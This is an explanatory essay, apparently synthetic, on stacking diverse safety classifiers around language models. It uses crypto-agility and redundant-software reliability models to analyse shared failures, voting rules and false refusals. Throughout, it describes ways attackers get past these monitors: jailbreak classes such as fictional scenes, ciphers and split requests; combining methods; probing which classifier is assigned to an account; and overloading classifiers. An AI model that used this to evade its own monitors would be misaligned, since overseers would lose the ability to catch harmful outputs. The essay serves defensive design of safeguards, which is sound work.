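# Interchangeable and diverse safety classifiers: how far independent implementations limit shared failures

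## The agility principle and what it would mean for safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a component that judges whether an AI system's input, output or internal state is harmful, so that the system can block it or flag it for review. Developers place classifiers around large language models because people keep finding prompts that get around a model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers also miss some attacks, so many developers deploy several around one model, hoping that one will catch an attack that another misses. How much protection this gives depends on whether the classifiers fail on the same attacks.

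Cryptographers and communication engineers have a similar problem with ciphers and hardware. Under one of their design principles, agility, a protective component should have several implementations that do the same job, fail in different ways and can easily replace one another. If developers had to build safety classifiers this way, fewer kinds of attack might defeat all of them at once, but this is still an open question.

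### Classifiers and the attacks on them

Classifiers can act at several points as a chatbot handles a message. An input classifier reads the message before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, either whole or piece by piece while the model is still writing. Many of these classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models that compare a text against a policy. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that uses the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, to estimate whether something harmful is under way. A guard model needs only text, so an operator can move it from one protected model to another. A probe fits only the model whose activations it was trained on, but running it takes very little extra computation because the protected model has already done most of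 the computing.

"Monitor" and "filter" also mean the same components. The safeguards around one model form a safeguard stack, and each safeguard is a member of the stack.

Any classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, which is called a false refusal. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, so the share of attacks a classifier catches means little without its false-refusal rate.

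An attack class is a family of attacks that work by the same method. Wrapping a request in a fictional scene is one class, whatever the scene. Writing it in a cipher is another, and splitting it into innocent-looking pieces is a third. The boundaries between classes are partly a matter of judgment, since each cipher could be counted as its own class, so any count of attack classes is imprecise. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the particular defence in use, for instance by submitting thousands of variants and keeping those that come closest to passing. A defence's good results on a fixed list of old attacks are weak evidence that it will stop adaptive ones.

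### From replaceable ciphers to agile hardware

Encryption algorithms eventually have to be replaced, because computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks, but replacing them takes a surprisingly long time. Triple DES, a stopgap for the encryption standard of 1977, appeared in 1999, and its successor AES followed in 2001. Triple DES still remained in many applications until the US standards institute NIST disallowed it in 2024 (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*). The NIST white paper treats crypto agility as the remedy, meaning the ability to replace and adapt algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations.

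The demand for crypto-agility is more than two decades old, according to *On the State of Crypto-Agility* by Alnahawi, Schmitt and colleagues. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026) points to an early use of the term in an internet standards document about RADIUS, a protocol for checking who may join a network. In *Toward a Common Understanding of Cryptographic Agility* (2024), Näther, Herzinger and colleagues screened 84 sources and found no consensus among the 48 that offered their own definition. They propose reducing the concept to the "changeability of cryptographic entities". A system that could swap one cipher for a close relative with the same weakness would meet that definition.

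The demand that the alternatives differ comes from a separate source, *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015). Housley wrote it as advice to protocol designers for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. He recommends diverse algorithms where a protocol requires more than one, so that a mathematical advance against one leaves the others secure. He also recommends using all of them routinely, since an unused fallback may turn out not to work.

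*Agile quantum communication* (Richter, Thornton and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to hardware. In the usual picture of agile software, middleware separates applications from the "crypto-core", so an operator who learns of a new attack can replace the core and leave everything else in place. The quantum counterpart sends pulses of light, each in one of four phases, through optical fibre to a detector. The same senders and receivers can support digital signatures, secret sharing (in which recipients can recover a secret only by working together) and the distribution of encryption keys. Switching protocols means changing the software that processes the measurements. The demonstration system signed a one-bit message in under 0.05 milliseconds over 2 kilometres of fibre, and in under 0.2 seconds over 20 kilometres.

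The experiment showed that it is easy to switch between signatures, secret sharing and key distribution, but these are different tasks. It did not show that it is easy to switch between rival ways of doing one task. The Quantum Flagship, the European programme that included the work, describes the version in *Physical Review X* as defining two concepts, agility and versatility. Näther and colleagues also separate them: a versatile chip supports several schemes by design but may have no way of adding a new one. Richter and colleagues urge caution about borrowing the idea at all, because agility changes its meaning in quantum cryptography. They write that the core there can be proved secure on information-theoretic grounds, so the remaining reasons to switch are flawed implementations and better protocols.

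Máté Galambos, Ángeles Vázquez-Castro and László Bacsárdi generalised the principle in a May 2025 conference paper, *Hardware Supported Crypto-Agility in Quantum Key Distribution and Physical Layer Security*. Physical-layer security relies on the physical properties of the communication medium, such as the way a radio channel fades between two particular antennas, according to the IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security's *White Paper on Physical Layer Security* (2026). Because this protection depends on hardware, a theory of agility that covers only swapping algorithms does not fit it well.

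An encyclopedia article on cryptographic agility summarises the 2025 framework. Its unit is the functional component, which may be hardware, software or even a department of an organisation, and which typically turns an input into an output. The component is agile if it can produce that output by several distinct processes that meet three conditions:

- Interchangeability: the processes are similar enough to serve the same purpose. A device might generate random numbers in several ways, for example.
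- Diversity: the processes differ in a way that matters, such as independent failure modes, separate vulnerabilities or different operating ranges.
- Switchability: moving from one process to another costs little in time, money or administration, and the end user hardly notices.

Ideally, the specification of an agile system states how its designers measure each of these. "Diversity" has an older sense in the same field, which *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes as the use of several antennas, relays or receivers to make interception harder. In the framework, the word means differences between implementations.

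### The three conditions applied to classifiers

Galambos and colleagues wrote about communication hardware, so their conditions apply to safety classifiers only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

Interchangeable classifiers need, at a minimum, the same written policy on which requests count as harmful and the same limit on false refusals. A common interface does not guarantee either. Näther and colleagues describe a similar problem in cryptography, where a library keeps its interface but replaces a stateless signature scheme with a stateful one, which must keep track of its past use. Programs that relied on the old behaviour are then unsafe. Two guard models that both return "allow" or "block" can also differ in ways the interface does not show. If one developer counted questions about drug doses as harmful and another did not, an operator who swaps the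 models has changed the policy. The two models will also look more diverse than they are, because they disagree wherever their policies differ, and that disagreement does not help against attacks.

Safety classifiers need to fail for different reasons, and having different developers or architectures is at best a hint that they do. Cryptographers can choose public-key algorithms that rest on different mathematical problems, each believed to be hard. Even then, the algorithms can share a weakness. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve schemes depend on discrete logarithms, but a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break them all. Barker and colleagues stress that the current migration therefore has to replace all of today's public-key algorithms, whereas earlier migrations each replaced a single algorithm.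 Classifier designers have no comparable theory of failure to help them pick a diverse set. Two guard models from rival companies may have learned from the same data and share its gaps, so finding out whether they fail differently requires attacking both and comparing the results.

Classifiers are easier to switch than cryptographic algorithms. Much of the delay in cryptography arises because both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm. According to Housley, the move from the hash function SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use, partly because infrastructure providers would not switch until all their potential clients could. Software interfaces also make switching harder. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) examined six representative interfaces and found that all of them require the programmer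 to name a particular algorithm when creating a key. A company that runs a language model on its own servers doesn't need anyone else to support a new classifier, so it can replace an output classifier as soon as it has tested the new one and set its threshold. Probes take a little more work, because each new version of the protected model needs a new probe. Developers lose this advantage when anyone can download a model's weights, because they can't control which classifiers, if any, other people use with their copies.

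### Four arrangements and the common set

A system with several classifiers needs a rule for combining their decisions. Under a unanimity veto, every classifier examines every request and any one can block it, so an attack must pass them all. The closest analogue in cryptography is the hybrid scheme, which derives one shared secret from both a traditional algorithm and a quantum-resistant one. Barker and colleagues describe the assumption behind it as being that at least one of the two will remain strong. Under a majority vote, the system blocks a request only when more than half of the classifiers flag it.

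Other arrangements consult one classifier at a time. The system can draw one at random for each request, much as Lars Knudsen's "dynamic encryption" has the sender pick a cipher from a large pool for every transaction. Or the operator can keep one classifier live and hold the others in reserve to replace it when it fails. Housley similarly recommends that protocols have a primary suite of algorithms and an independent secondary suite that is widely deployed before anyone finds a flaw in the primary.

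How well these arrangements work depends on the common set, which is the set of attack classes that beat every implementation. Suppose there are three classifiers and eight attack classes. Classes 1 to 4 beat classifier A, classes 3 to 6 beat B, and classes 4, 6, 7 and 8 beat C. Every class beats at least one classifier, but the common set contains only class 4. The table shows the result for each class under the four arrangements, with A as the live classifier in the last column.

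| Attack class | Beats | Unanimity veto | Majority vote | Random choice | A live, B and C in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | fails | fails | succeeds 1 time in 3 | succeeds until the operator switches |
| 3 | A and B | fails | succeeds | succeeds 2 times in 3 | succeeds until the operator switches to C |
| 4 | A, B and C | succeeds | succeeds | always succeeds | succeeds whichever is live |
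| 5 | B | fails | fails | succeeds 1 time in 3 | fails unless B goes live |
| 6 | B and C | fails | succeeds | succeeds 2 times in 3 | fails until the operator switches |
| 7 and 8 | C | fails | fails | succeeds 1 time in 3 | fails unless C goes live |

The veto does best, with only one class succeeding against it. Its benefit should be measured against a single classifier, where four classes succeed, rather than against a system that needs approval from only one of the three classifiers, where all eight do. Three classes succeed against the majority vote. Random choice gives every class some chance. Averaged over the eight classes, an attempt succeeds half the time, the same rate as against A, B or C alone, and an attacker with a class that works one time in three needs three tries on average. Random choice still has some value where failed tries have consequences, for example if the operator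 suspends accounts after a few blocked requests.

Keeping classifiers in reserve shortens the time an attack works but does little to reduce the number of attacks that work. Four classes of attack work at any moment. If the operator notices class 3 in use and switches to classifier C, that class stops working, but classes 6, 7 and 8 start to work. The benefit also depends on somebody noticing the attack. One advantage of reserves is that attackers cannot practise against a classifier that has never gone live. The operator can keep this advantage while following Housley's advice to exercise the fallback, by running the reserve classifiers on real traffic and recording their verdicts without acting on them.

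The veto's advantage can come with more false refusals. Suppose each of the three classifiers wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests. Random choice and a single live classifier keep the rate at 1%, and a majority vote cannot push it above 1.5%. Under the veto, the rate ranges from 1% if the classifiers all refuse the same harmless requests to 3% if they never refuse the same one. An operator who wants a veto therefore needs classifiers that miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests, which would be an odd combination to expect from independently built systems. If the whole stack may refuse no more than 1% of harmless requests, each classifier may need a more permissive threshold, and attack classes that used to fail against it may begin to succeed. The veto and majority vote also run three classifiers on every request, while the other arrangements run one.

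An attacker may also be able to beat all three classifiers by combining methods from outside the common set. Class 3 beats A and B, and class 7 beats C, so a request that uses both methods beats all three if neither method interferes with the other. In the example, five pairs of classes have this property (3 with 6, 7 or 8, and 6 with 1 or 2), and so do four triples that take one class against each classifier, such as 1, 5 and 7. Some combinations will not work in practice. For example, a request in cipher inside a fictional scene inside a long conversation may confuse the protected model so badly that its answer is useless. The common set of single methods is therefore a lower bound on what gets through a veto, and the count with all combinations is an upper bound.

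When classifiers take turns, an attacker does not need to combine methods in one request. Someone who holds classes 3 and 6 can use class 3 while A is live, either class while B is live, and class 6 while C is live.

### What agility has cost cryptography

The main drawback of agility in cryptography has been complexity. Every additional algorithm means more code, and Housley warns that rarely run code can hold bugs that nobody has found. He recommends measuring which algorithms are in use and removing the rest. Näther and colleagues note that attempts to make the key-exchange protocol IKEv2 safe against quantum computers added a good deal of logic and multiplied the testing required. Like rarely run code, a reserve classifier that nobody has retested since the last model update may have faults that nobody has found.

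When a system can choose between implementations, attackers can also try to manipulate the choice. If two computers negotiate which cipher to use and nothing protects the negotiation, an attacker in the middle can steer them to the weakest one both support. Barker and colleagues recommend integrity protection for the negotiation as the defence against this downgrade attack. A safety system would have a similar weakness if it chose a classifier by some feature of the request that the user controls, such as its language or length, because an attacker could vary that feature to reach the weakest classifier. The veto gives attackers no such choice to manipulate, provided that the system blocks a request when one member crashes or runs out of time. If it lets the request through instead, an attacker can get past a classifier by overloading it.

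Operators can even downgrade their own security. Housley recalls that after researchers published BEAST, an attack on the protocol that secures web traffic, many sites turned off modern algorithms and went back to older, clearly weaker ones. An operator could make the same mistake by dropping a good classifier because of one well-publicised failure and switching to a reserve with more weaknesses.

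Some designers have concluded that agility is not worth it. WireGuard, a program for encrypted network tunnels, uses one fixed set of algorithms. Donenfeld (2017), in *WireGuard*, says that it "intentionally lacks cipher and protocol agility" because agility makes a system vastly more complex, and cites the continuing vulnerabilities in the web's encryption protocols as evidence. A Linux implementation takes under 4,000 lines of code, which is short enough to audit carefully. If one of the algorithms breaks, every endpoint has to update. The kernel developer James Bottomley objected to that passage in August 2018, in an exchange that Donenfeld (2018) quotes on the Linux kernel mailing list. Housley had already described a case that supports Bottomley's side. The first Wi-Fi standard offered a single encryption method, WEP, and tied many details of the protocol to it. When WEP proved weak,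 replacing it took a very large effort.

An AI company that runs its own servers can update its one endpoint at any time, which removes much of the objection to WireGuard's approach. It could spend the money for three classifiers on a single better one and patch that quickly. To match the veto at the same rate of false refusals, the single classifier in the example could fail against at most one of the eight classes. The case for three classifiers therefore depends on the common set being small, which was an assumption in the example.

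## What mathematical models say about failing together

In the example with eight attack classes, each class either always got past a given classifier or never did. Real classifiers catch some versions of an attack and miss others, so a more realistic model uses probabilities. Engineers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1980s for redundant software, in which a system runs several programs written to the same specification in case one has a bug.

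### Two classifiers under a veto

Suppose one classifier misses a fraction p₁ of attacks and another misses a fraction p₂. Under a unanimity veto, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which is called a coincident failure. The rate of coincident failures is p₁ × p₂ only if the second classifier is no more likely than usual to miss the attacks that the first one misses.

The error correlation, written φ, measures how far this is from being true. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two records of failure, each with a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. Rearranging its definition gives the exact rate of coincident failure:

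P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to safeguards around language models. If each classifier misses 10% of attacks, the square root equals 0.09 and the results are as follows.

| φ | Both miss | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |
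| 0.3 | 0.037 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

At φ = 0.6, attacks get through more than six times as often as they would if the failures were independent, though the second classifier still stops about a third of what the first lets through. The top row shows the lowest φ possible at these miss rates, because the joint failure rate can't go below zero. Although this correlation looks only slightly negative, it would mean that no attack in the sample beats both classifiers.

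φ is hard to compare across pairs of classifiers because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one classifier misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 40%, φ cannot exceed 0.41. It reaches that value when the weaker classifier misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding the weaker one catches no more attacks. If two classifiers each miss 10% and have the same φ, the second catches more than half of the attacks the first misses.

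The identity also requires both classifiers to judge the same input. This condition is not met if an earlier safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one receives it, or if a tester optimises one prompt against the first classifier and a separate prompt against the second.

With three classifiers, knowing φ for every pair is not enough to work out how often all three fail together. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks and every pair has φ = 0.3, so that each pair fails together on 3.7% of attacks. The share that all three miss could then be anything from zero, if each pair fails together on different attacks, to 3.7%, if every pair fails together on the same attacks. To find out how much gets through a veto of three, a tester has to count the attacks that all three miss.

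### Why independent development does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since the chance of joint failure probably varies between inputs. They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Developing two programs independently then amounts to drawing two at random from the population.

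For a particular input, the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over the inputs the system receives. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When some inputs are harder than others, programs written by teams that have never met will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

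The effect can be very large. Suppose θ is 0.01 for 90% of attacks and 0.91 for the other 10%. A randomly chosen classifier misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1 of attacks. Two independently developed classifiers both miss 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.8281, or about 0.083, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates would give 0.01. The correlation φ is 0.81, although neither developer copied from the other, because the same attacks are hard for both classifiers. An attack that the first classifier misses is probably one of the hard ones, so the second misses it too with probability 0.83.

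Adding more classifiers of the same kind reduces shared failures slowly. Three classifiers all miss the same 7.5% of attacks, and ten all miss the same 3.9%. If their failures were independent, these rates would be one in a thousand and one in ten billion.

Smaller differences in difficulty also produce some dependence. Eckhardt and Lee compare the programs to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. They also had no data on how difficulty varies in critical software, so they guessed a distribution that they thought plausible. In it, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest inputs, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs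 would then cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

Majority voting does especially badly on hard inputs. If more than half of the population of classifiers fails on an input, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely. A majority of three classifiers misses 9.8% of the attacks described above and a majority of five misses 9.9%, which is barely better than the 10% missed by a single classifier.

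For safety classifiers, the population is every classifier that developers might train to enforce the same policy. An attack class is in the common set if θ is close to 1 for every method in use. Keeping the developers apart doesn't make such a class any easier to detect. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that teams with the same schooling and reference books can have the same blind spots even when they work in perfect isolation.

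Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, considered θ practically impossible to estimate for new software, because it would take many independently written programs. This is less of an obstacle for guard models, because a tester can download several and run them all on one attack. The fraction that miss it is an estimate of θ, but only for attacks the tester already has and for the population of models that happen to be available.

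Failures can also coincide because a later step in the programs hides errors most of the time. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes programs whose output is the logical OR of several conditions. An error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, so errors in two programs become visible at the same moments. If the internal errors are independent, the programs fail together about 1/P₀ times as often as multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, where P₀ is the probability that the correct output is false.

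A protected language model can also make its classifiers' failures appear correlated in tests. Testers usually count an attack as successful only if it passes the classifier and the model then gives a harmful answer. Suppose the model complies with 20% of attacks, and two classifiers each miss half of all attacks, independently of each other and of the model. Each classifier then appears to fail on 10% of attacks and both fail on 5%, which gives φ = 0.44. All of this correlation comes from the model. To assess the classifiers themselves, testers should therefore record each classifier's verdict separately from the final result.

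### Different methods and separate teams

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two teams to use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. With θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other, the result becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

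The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so classifiers from two methods can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose method A produces classifiers that miss 91% of one tenth of attacks and 1% of the rest, and method B has the same numbers but a different hard tenth. Each classifier still misses 10% overall, but about 0.2% of attacks get past both, compared with 8.3% when the hard tenth is the same. If the methods share half of their hard attacks, 4.2% get past both. Nearly all of these joint failures are on the shared hard attacks, so the benefit of a second method depends on how many hard attacks it shares with the first.

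Negative covariance is much easier to prove possible than to find. In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller obtained a positive correlation from the best-known experiment with independently written programs. The negative correlation they obtained came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the reviewers call rather contrived. The reviewers saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. But they thought some difference between methods was always likely, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's formula the pessimistic extreme for equally good methods.

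The condition that the methods be equally good matters. Suppose classifiers built by method A miss 20% of attacks in one tenth of cases and none elsewhere. Two of them fail together on 0.4% of attacks. Classifiers built by method B miss 50% of attacks in that same tenth and 90% in a different tenth, where A misses none. Although the two methods have very different weaknesses, pairing A with B gives a joint failure rate of 1%, which is worse than pairing two A classifiers, because B misses more attacks than A in the only tenth where A fails.

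For larger stacks under a veto, Littlewood and Miller proved that spreading the available methods as evenly as possible is best, all else being equal. An operator with five classifiers and three methods should split the classifiers two, two and one rather than three, one and one. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three classifiers. Littlewood and colleagues add that using different methods can make such a vote less reliable than running the same program three times.

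These results assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini extended the analysis to teams that share something, such as a set of test cases, a deadline or a clarification of the specification. They looked for conditions that guarantee that separating the teams does not increase the expected rate of joint failure.

When two teams follow identical processes, separating them cannot make joint failure more likely on average. For example, if the teams had been sharing one randomly generated set of test cases, each could be given its own set generated in the same way. The rest of each process must stay the same for this result to hold. Dropping the shared tests without replacing them would also remove a common influence, but both programs would probably get worse.

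When the teams follow different processes, separating them cannot increase joint failure if the shared factor affects both teams in the same direction on every input. A deadline is a plausible example, since extra time should help both teams. If the shared factor makes an input harder for one team whenever it makes that input easier for the other, separating the teams increases joint failure.

Two classifiers can share fewer failures when their teams coordinate their training data than when the teams work in isolation. Suppose a sample of training data has a 50% chance of including a given attack class, and a classifier misses the class exactly when its data lacks it. Two classifiers trained on the same sample both miss the class half the time. If they are trained on independently drawn samples, both miss it a quarter of the time. If a coordinator splits the known classes evenly between the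 two teams, the classifiers never miss the same known class. In all three cases, each classifier misses half the classes on average.

None of this helps with a class that is missing from every source of data. Instead of training two classifiers, a developer could also pool the two samples and train one. If that classifier learns everything in the pool, it misses a given class a quarter of the time, just like the pair, and has only one set of false refusals. The stronger argument for two classifiers is therefore that they differ in a way pooled data can't reproduce, for instance because one reads text and the other reads the protected model's activations.

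Salako and Strigini also show that if a pair built by method A and a pair built by method B have the same expected rate of joint failure, a pair with one of each will fail together no more often on average. The weak method B described earlier does not meet this condition, since two classifiers built that way would fail together on 10.6% of attacks. All of these guarantees concern averages over the programs a process might produce, so a particular pair can still do worse and needs to be tested.

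### Comparing the arrangements fairly

Under random choice among N classifiers, a single try with an attack class that beats k of them fails with probability 1 − k/N. The chance of at least one success within m independent tries is therefore:

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If a randomly chosen classifier from a pool of three checks each try, a class of attacks that beats one of the three has a 70% chance of success within three tries and a 98% chance within ten. If the pool grows to ten classifiers and the class still beats only one, the chance of success within ten tries falls to 65%, but it reaches 96% within thirty. The number of tries an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to N/k, where N is the number of classifiers in the pool and k is the number the class beats.

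A veto would stop this class every time, but an attacker who keeps rewording an attack can still get past a veto if the classifiers catch some versions and not others. Even if each new wording has only an independent 1% chance of passing every classifier, a hundred wordings give the attacker a 63% chance of success.

If three classifiers each refuse 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, a system that lets any one of them veto a request will refuse 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of harmless requests. A system that uses a majority vote will refuse only 0.03%. Such calculations can underestimate false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a combined false-refusal rate of 60% from the rates of individual safeguards, but the assembled stack had a rate of 83%.

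Comparing a veto of several classifiers with one classifier at its usual threshold overstates the veto's benefit, because the veto catches some attacks simply by refusing more of everything. A fair comparison sets both systems to the same overall false-refusal rate and then counts the attacks each one misses.

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests and for attacks follow two bell curves of the same width, and that it misses 10% of attacks when it refuses 1% of harmless requests. If two such classifiers run under a veto, where either can block a request, and their false refusals are independent, each must refuse only about 0.5% of harmless requests to keep the total at 1%. Meeting that limit raises each classifier's miss rate to 15%. If their misses are also independent, both miss 2.3% of attacks. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.6, both miss 10%, the same as one classifier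 alone. Without the adjustment for false refusals, the calculation would give 6.4% at that correlation.

The break-even point moves if the classifiers wrongly refuse the same harmless requests, because each can then keep a threshold closer to the original. It also moves if the money for the second classifier could have improved the first. Under the same assumptions, a single classifier would match the fully independent pair if its two bell curves were 20% further apart. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that the choice between two ordinary programs and one better program is a question of cost-effectiveness and can't be settled by a general theorem in favour of diversity.

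### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Every formula so far averages over inputs. Reactor software receives whatever inputs the reactor produces, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is still the right tool, since the defender doesn't know what attackers will try or when they will succeed. They accept that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in some respects. For example, intruders who discover a hole may use it intensively until someone closes it.

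Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer or network for signs of an attack. The system raises an alarm if either detector reacts. This is effectively a veto, and the Littlewood–Miller formula applies directly. The two detectors with the best individual records may not make the best pair, because the covariance also matters.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If one detector's miss rate is practically constant within a type, the covariance inside that type is zero, and multiplying the two detectors' miss rates gives the rate at which both miss. Without that assumption, the better detector's miss rate is still an upper bound on how often both miss. The following table applies this to two safety classifiers, using invented numbers.

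| Attack class | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent within the class | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scene | 60% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cipher | 30% | 50% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Split request | 10% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| All attacks | 100% | 20.2% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 6.4% |

Whatever the correlation within each class, the pair misses at most 6.4% of attacks, which is fewer than either classifier misses alone (B misses 8.2%). If failures are independent within each class, φ across all attacks is about 0.05, which would usually count as excellent diversity.

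But the bottom row depends on the mix of attacks, which Littlewood and Strigini note is under the attackers' control. If attackers stop using ciphers and fictional scenes and only split their requests, the pair misses at least 16% under the independence assumption, and up to 40% without it. At 16% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds more than 80% of the time. An overall φ measured on a fixed collection of attacks is a very poor guide to this risk.

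The example with a hard tenth of attacks shows this more clearly. An attacker who has found the hard tenth sends only those attacks, and a pair of classifiers drawn from one population misses 83% of them, because each classifier alone misses 91%. This happens even though failures within that tenth are independent and φ is zero, since every attack in it is equally hard. If the two methods have different hard tenths, the attacker's best choice gets past both classifiers with a probability of only 0.9%.

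For this reason, a requirement for diverse classifiers would work better if it limited the joint miss rate on the worst attack class instead of φ. This rate is also closer to the common set, which does not depend on how often attackers currently use each class. Such a limit can cover only the classes that someone has thought to test.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of seeking diversity. Separation keeps the developers or components apart and can be expected to achieve independence at best. Forced diversity requires different methods, without exact knowledge of what each will miss. Tailored diversity makes each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. In the table's example, an operator who wanted tailored diversity would look for a third classifier that recognises split requests well, even if its record on everything else was mediocre.

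### Guarantees by construction

In two fields of computer security, designers build systems so that certain attacks cannot defeat every component. The results from these fields therefore do not depend on estimating correlations between failures.

Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, in *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, define a (1,2)-robust combiner as a construction that takes two candidate schemes for a cryptographic task and performs the task securely even if one of them fails. The designer doesn't need to know which one will fail. Simple combiners exist for some basic tools, such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Combiners are considerably harder to build for oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of several messages without the sender learning which.

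A combiner can also be robust under one definition of security and not under another. A traditional way to combine two ciphers is a cascade, which encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with the other. *Folklore practice and theory of robust combiners* proves that the cascade is robust against an attacker who can obtain encryptions of chosen messages. It also shows that the cascade is not robust under a stricter definition, in which the attacker can also have other ciphertexts decrypted after seeing the one under attack.

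Like the cascade, the unanimity veto catches every attack if one of its two classifiers does, however bad the other is. But a broken classifier that refuses everything makes the whole system refuse everything. No rule based only on two classifiers' verdicts can protect against both missed attacks and false refusals, because a disagreement doesn't show which classifier is broken. A majority vote among three can protect against both, provided that two of the three are perfect.

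A learned classifier cannot satisfy the premise of these guarantees. Cryptographers can reasonably hope that a well-studied cipher fully meets its specification, because years of attempts to break it have failed, but nobody expects a safety classifier to catch every attack. A weaker premise would be that every attack class has at least one classifier that catches everything in it, but this amounts to assuming that the common set is empty, which is what the operator wanted to establish.

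N-variant systems come closer to what an operator of safety classifiers would need. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that runs several automatically generated variants of a program on the same input and watches for differences in their behaviour. An attacker has to compromise all the variants with the same input, which is impossible if the designer ensures that no input compromises more than one of them. For example, some attacks need the exact address of something in memory. The designer can place one variant entirely in the lower half of the address range and the other in the upper half, so that an address valid in one is invalid in the other. An attack that uses the address then crashes one of the variants, and the crash reveals the attack. The prototype covered attacks of this type and attacks that inject code. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*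 (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues) later extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data.

The protection does not depend on secrecy, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing exactly how the variants differ. Earlier techniques for diversifying software relied on a secret key, and in a talk also called *N-Variant Systems*, Evans (2006) warned that attackers can work out such a key by incremental probing. A system that permanently assigns each account one classifier at random relies on a similar secret. An attacker could send a few test prompts to find out which classifier the account has, then choose an attack that gets past it.

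Learned classifiers meet some of the conditions for an N-variant system, because they need no secret and under a veto they all receive the same request. But the variants of a program should behave identically on normal inputs, so any difference signals an attack. Classifiers often disagree about harmless requests near the policy boundary, so treating every disagreement as an attack produces false refusals.

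The condition that the sets of successful attacks be disjoint is a much bigger problem. The designer of the two memory layouts knows that no address lies in both halves of the range. A classifier's blind spots result from its training, and no known method of training two networks guarantees that their blind spots don't overlap. Having one classifier read requests and the other read answers doesn't guarantee it either, because someone who asks a question in cipher and requests the answer in cipher may get past both.

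Fixed rules can sometimes guarantee protection against a narrow class of attacks. A program that rejects every message longer than a set limit will stop all attacks that need a longer message, whatever the learned classifiers do. It also blocks long documents from harmless users, and attackers can respond by splitting the message. Most classes of attack on language models do not depend on a feature that a simple rule could recognise, so the operator has to rely on testing for those classes.

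### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to techniques for training AI systems to behave safely. It starts with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai tabulate seven techniques against seven failure modes, defined as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

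Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and RLAIF replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In the table, all three share five failure modes:

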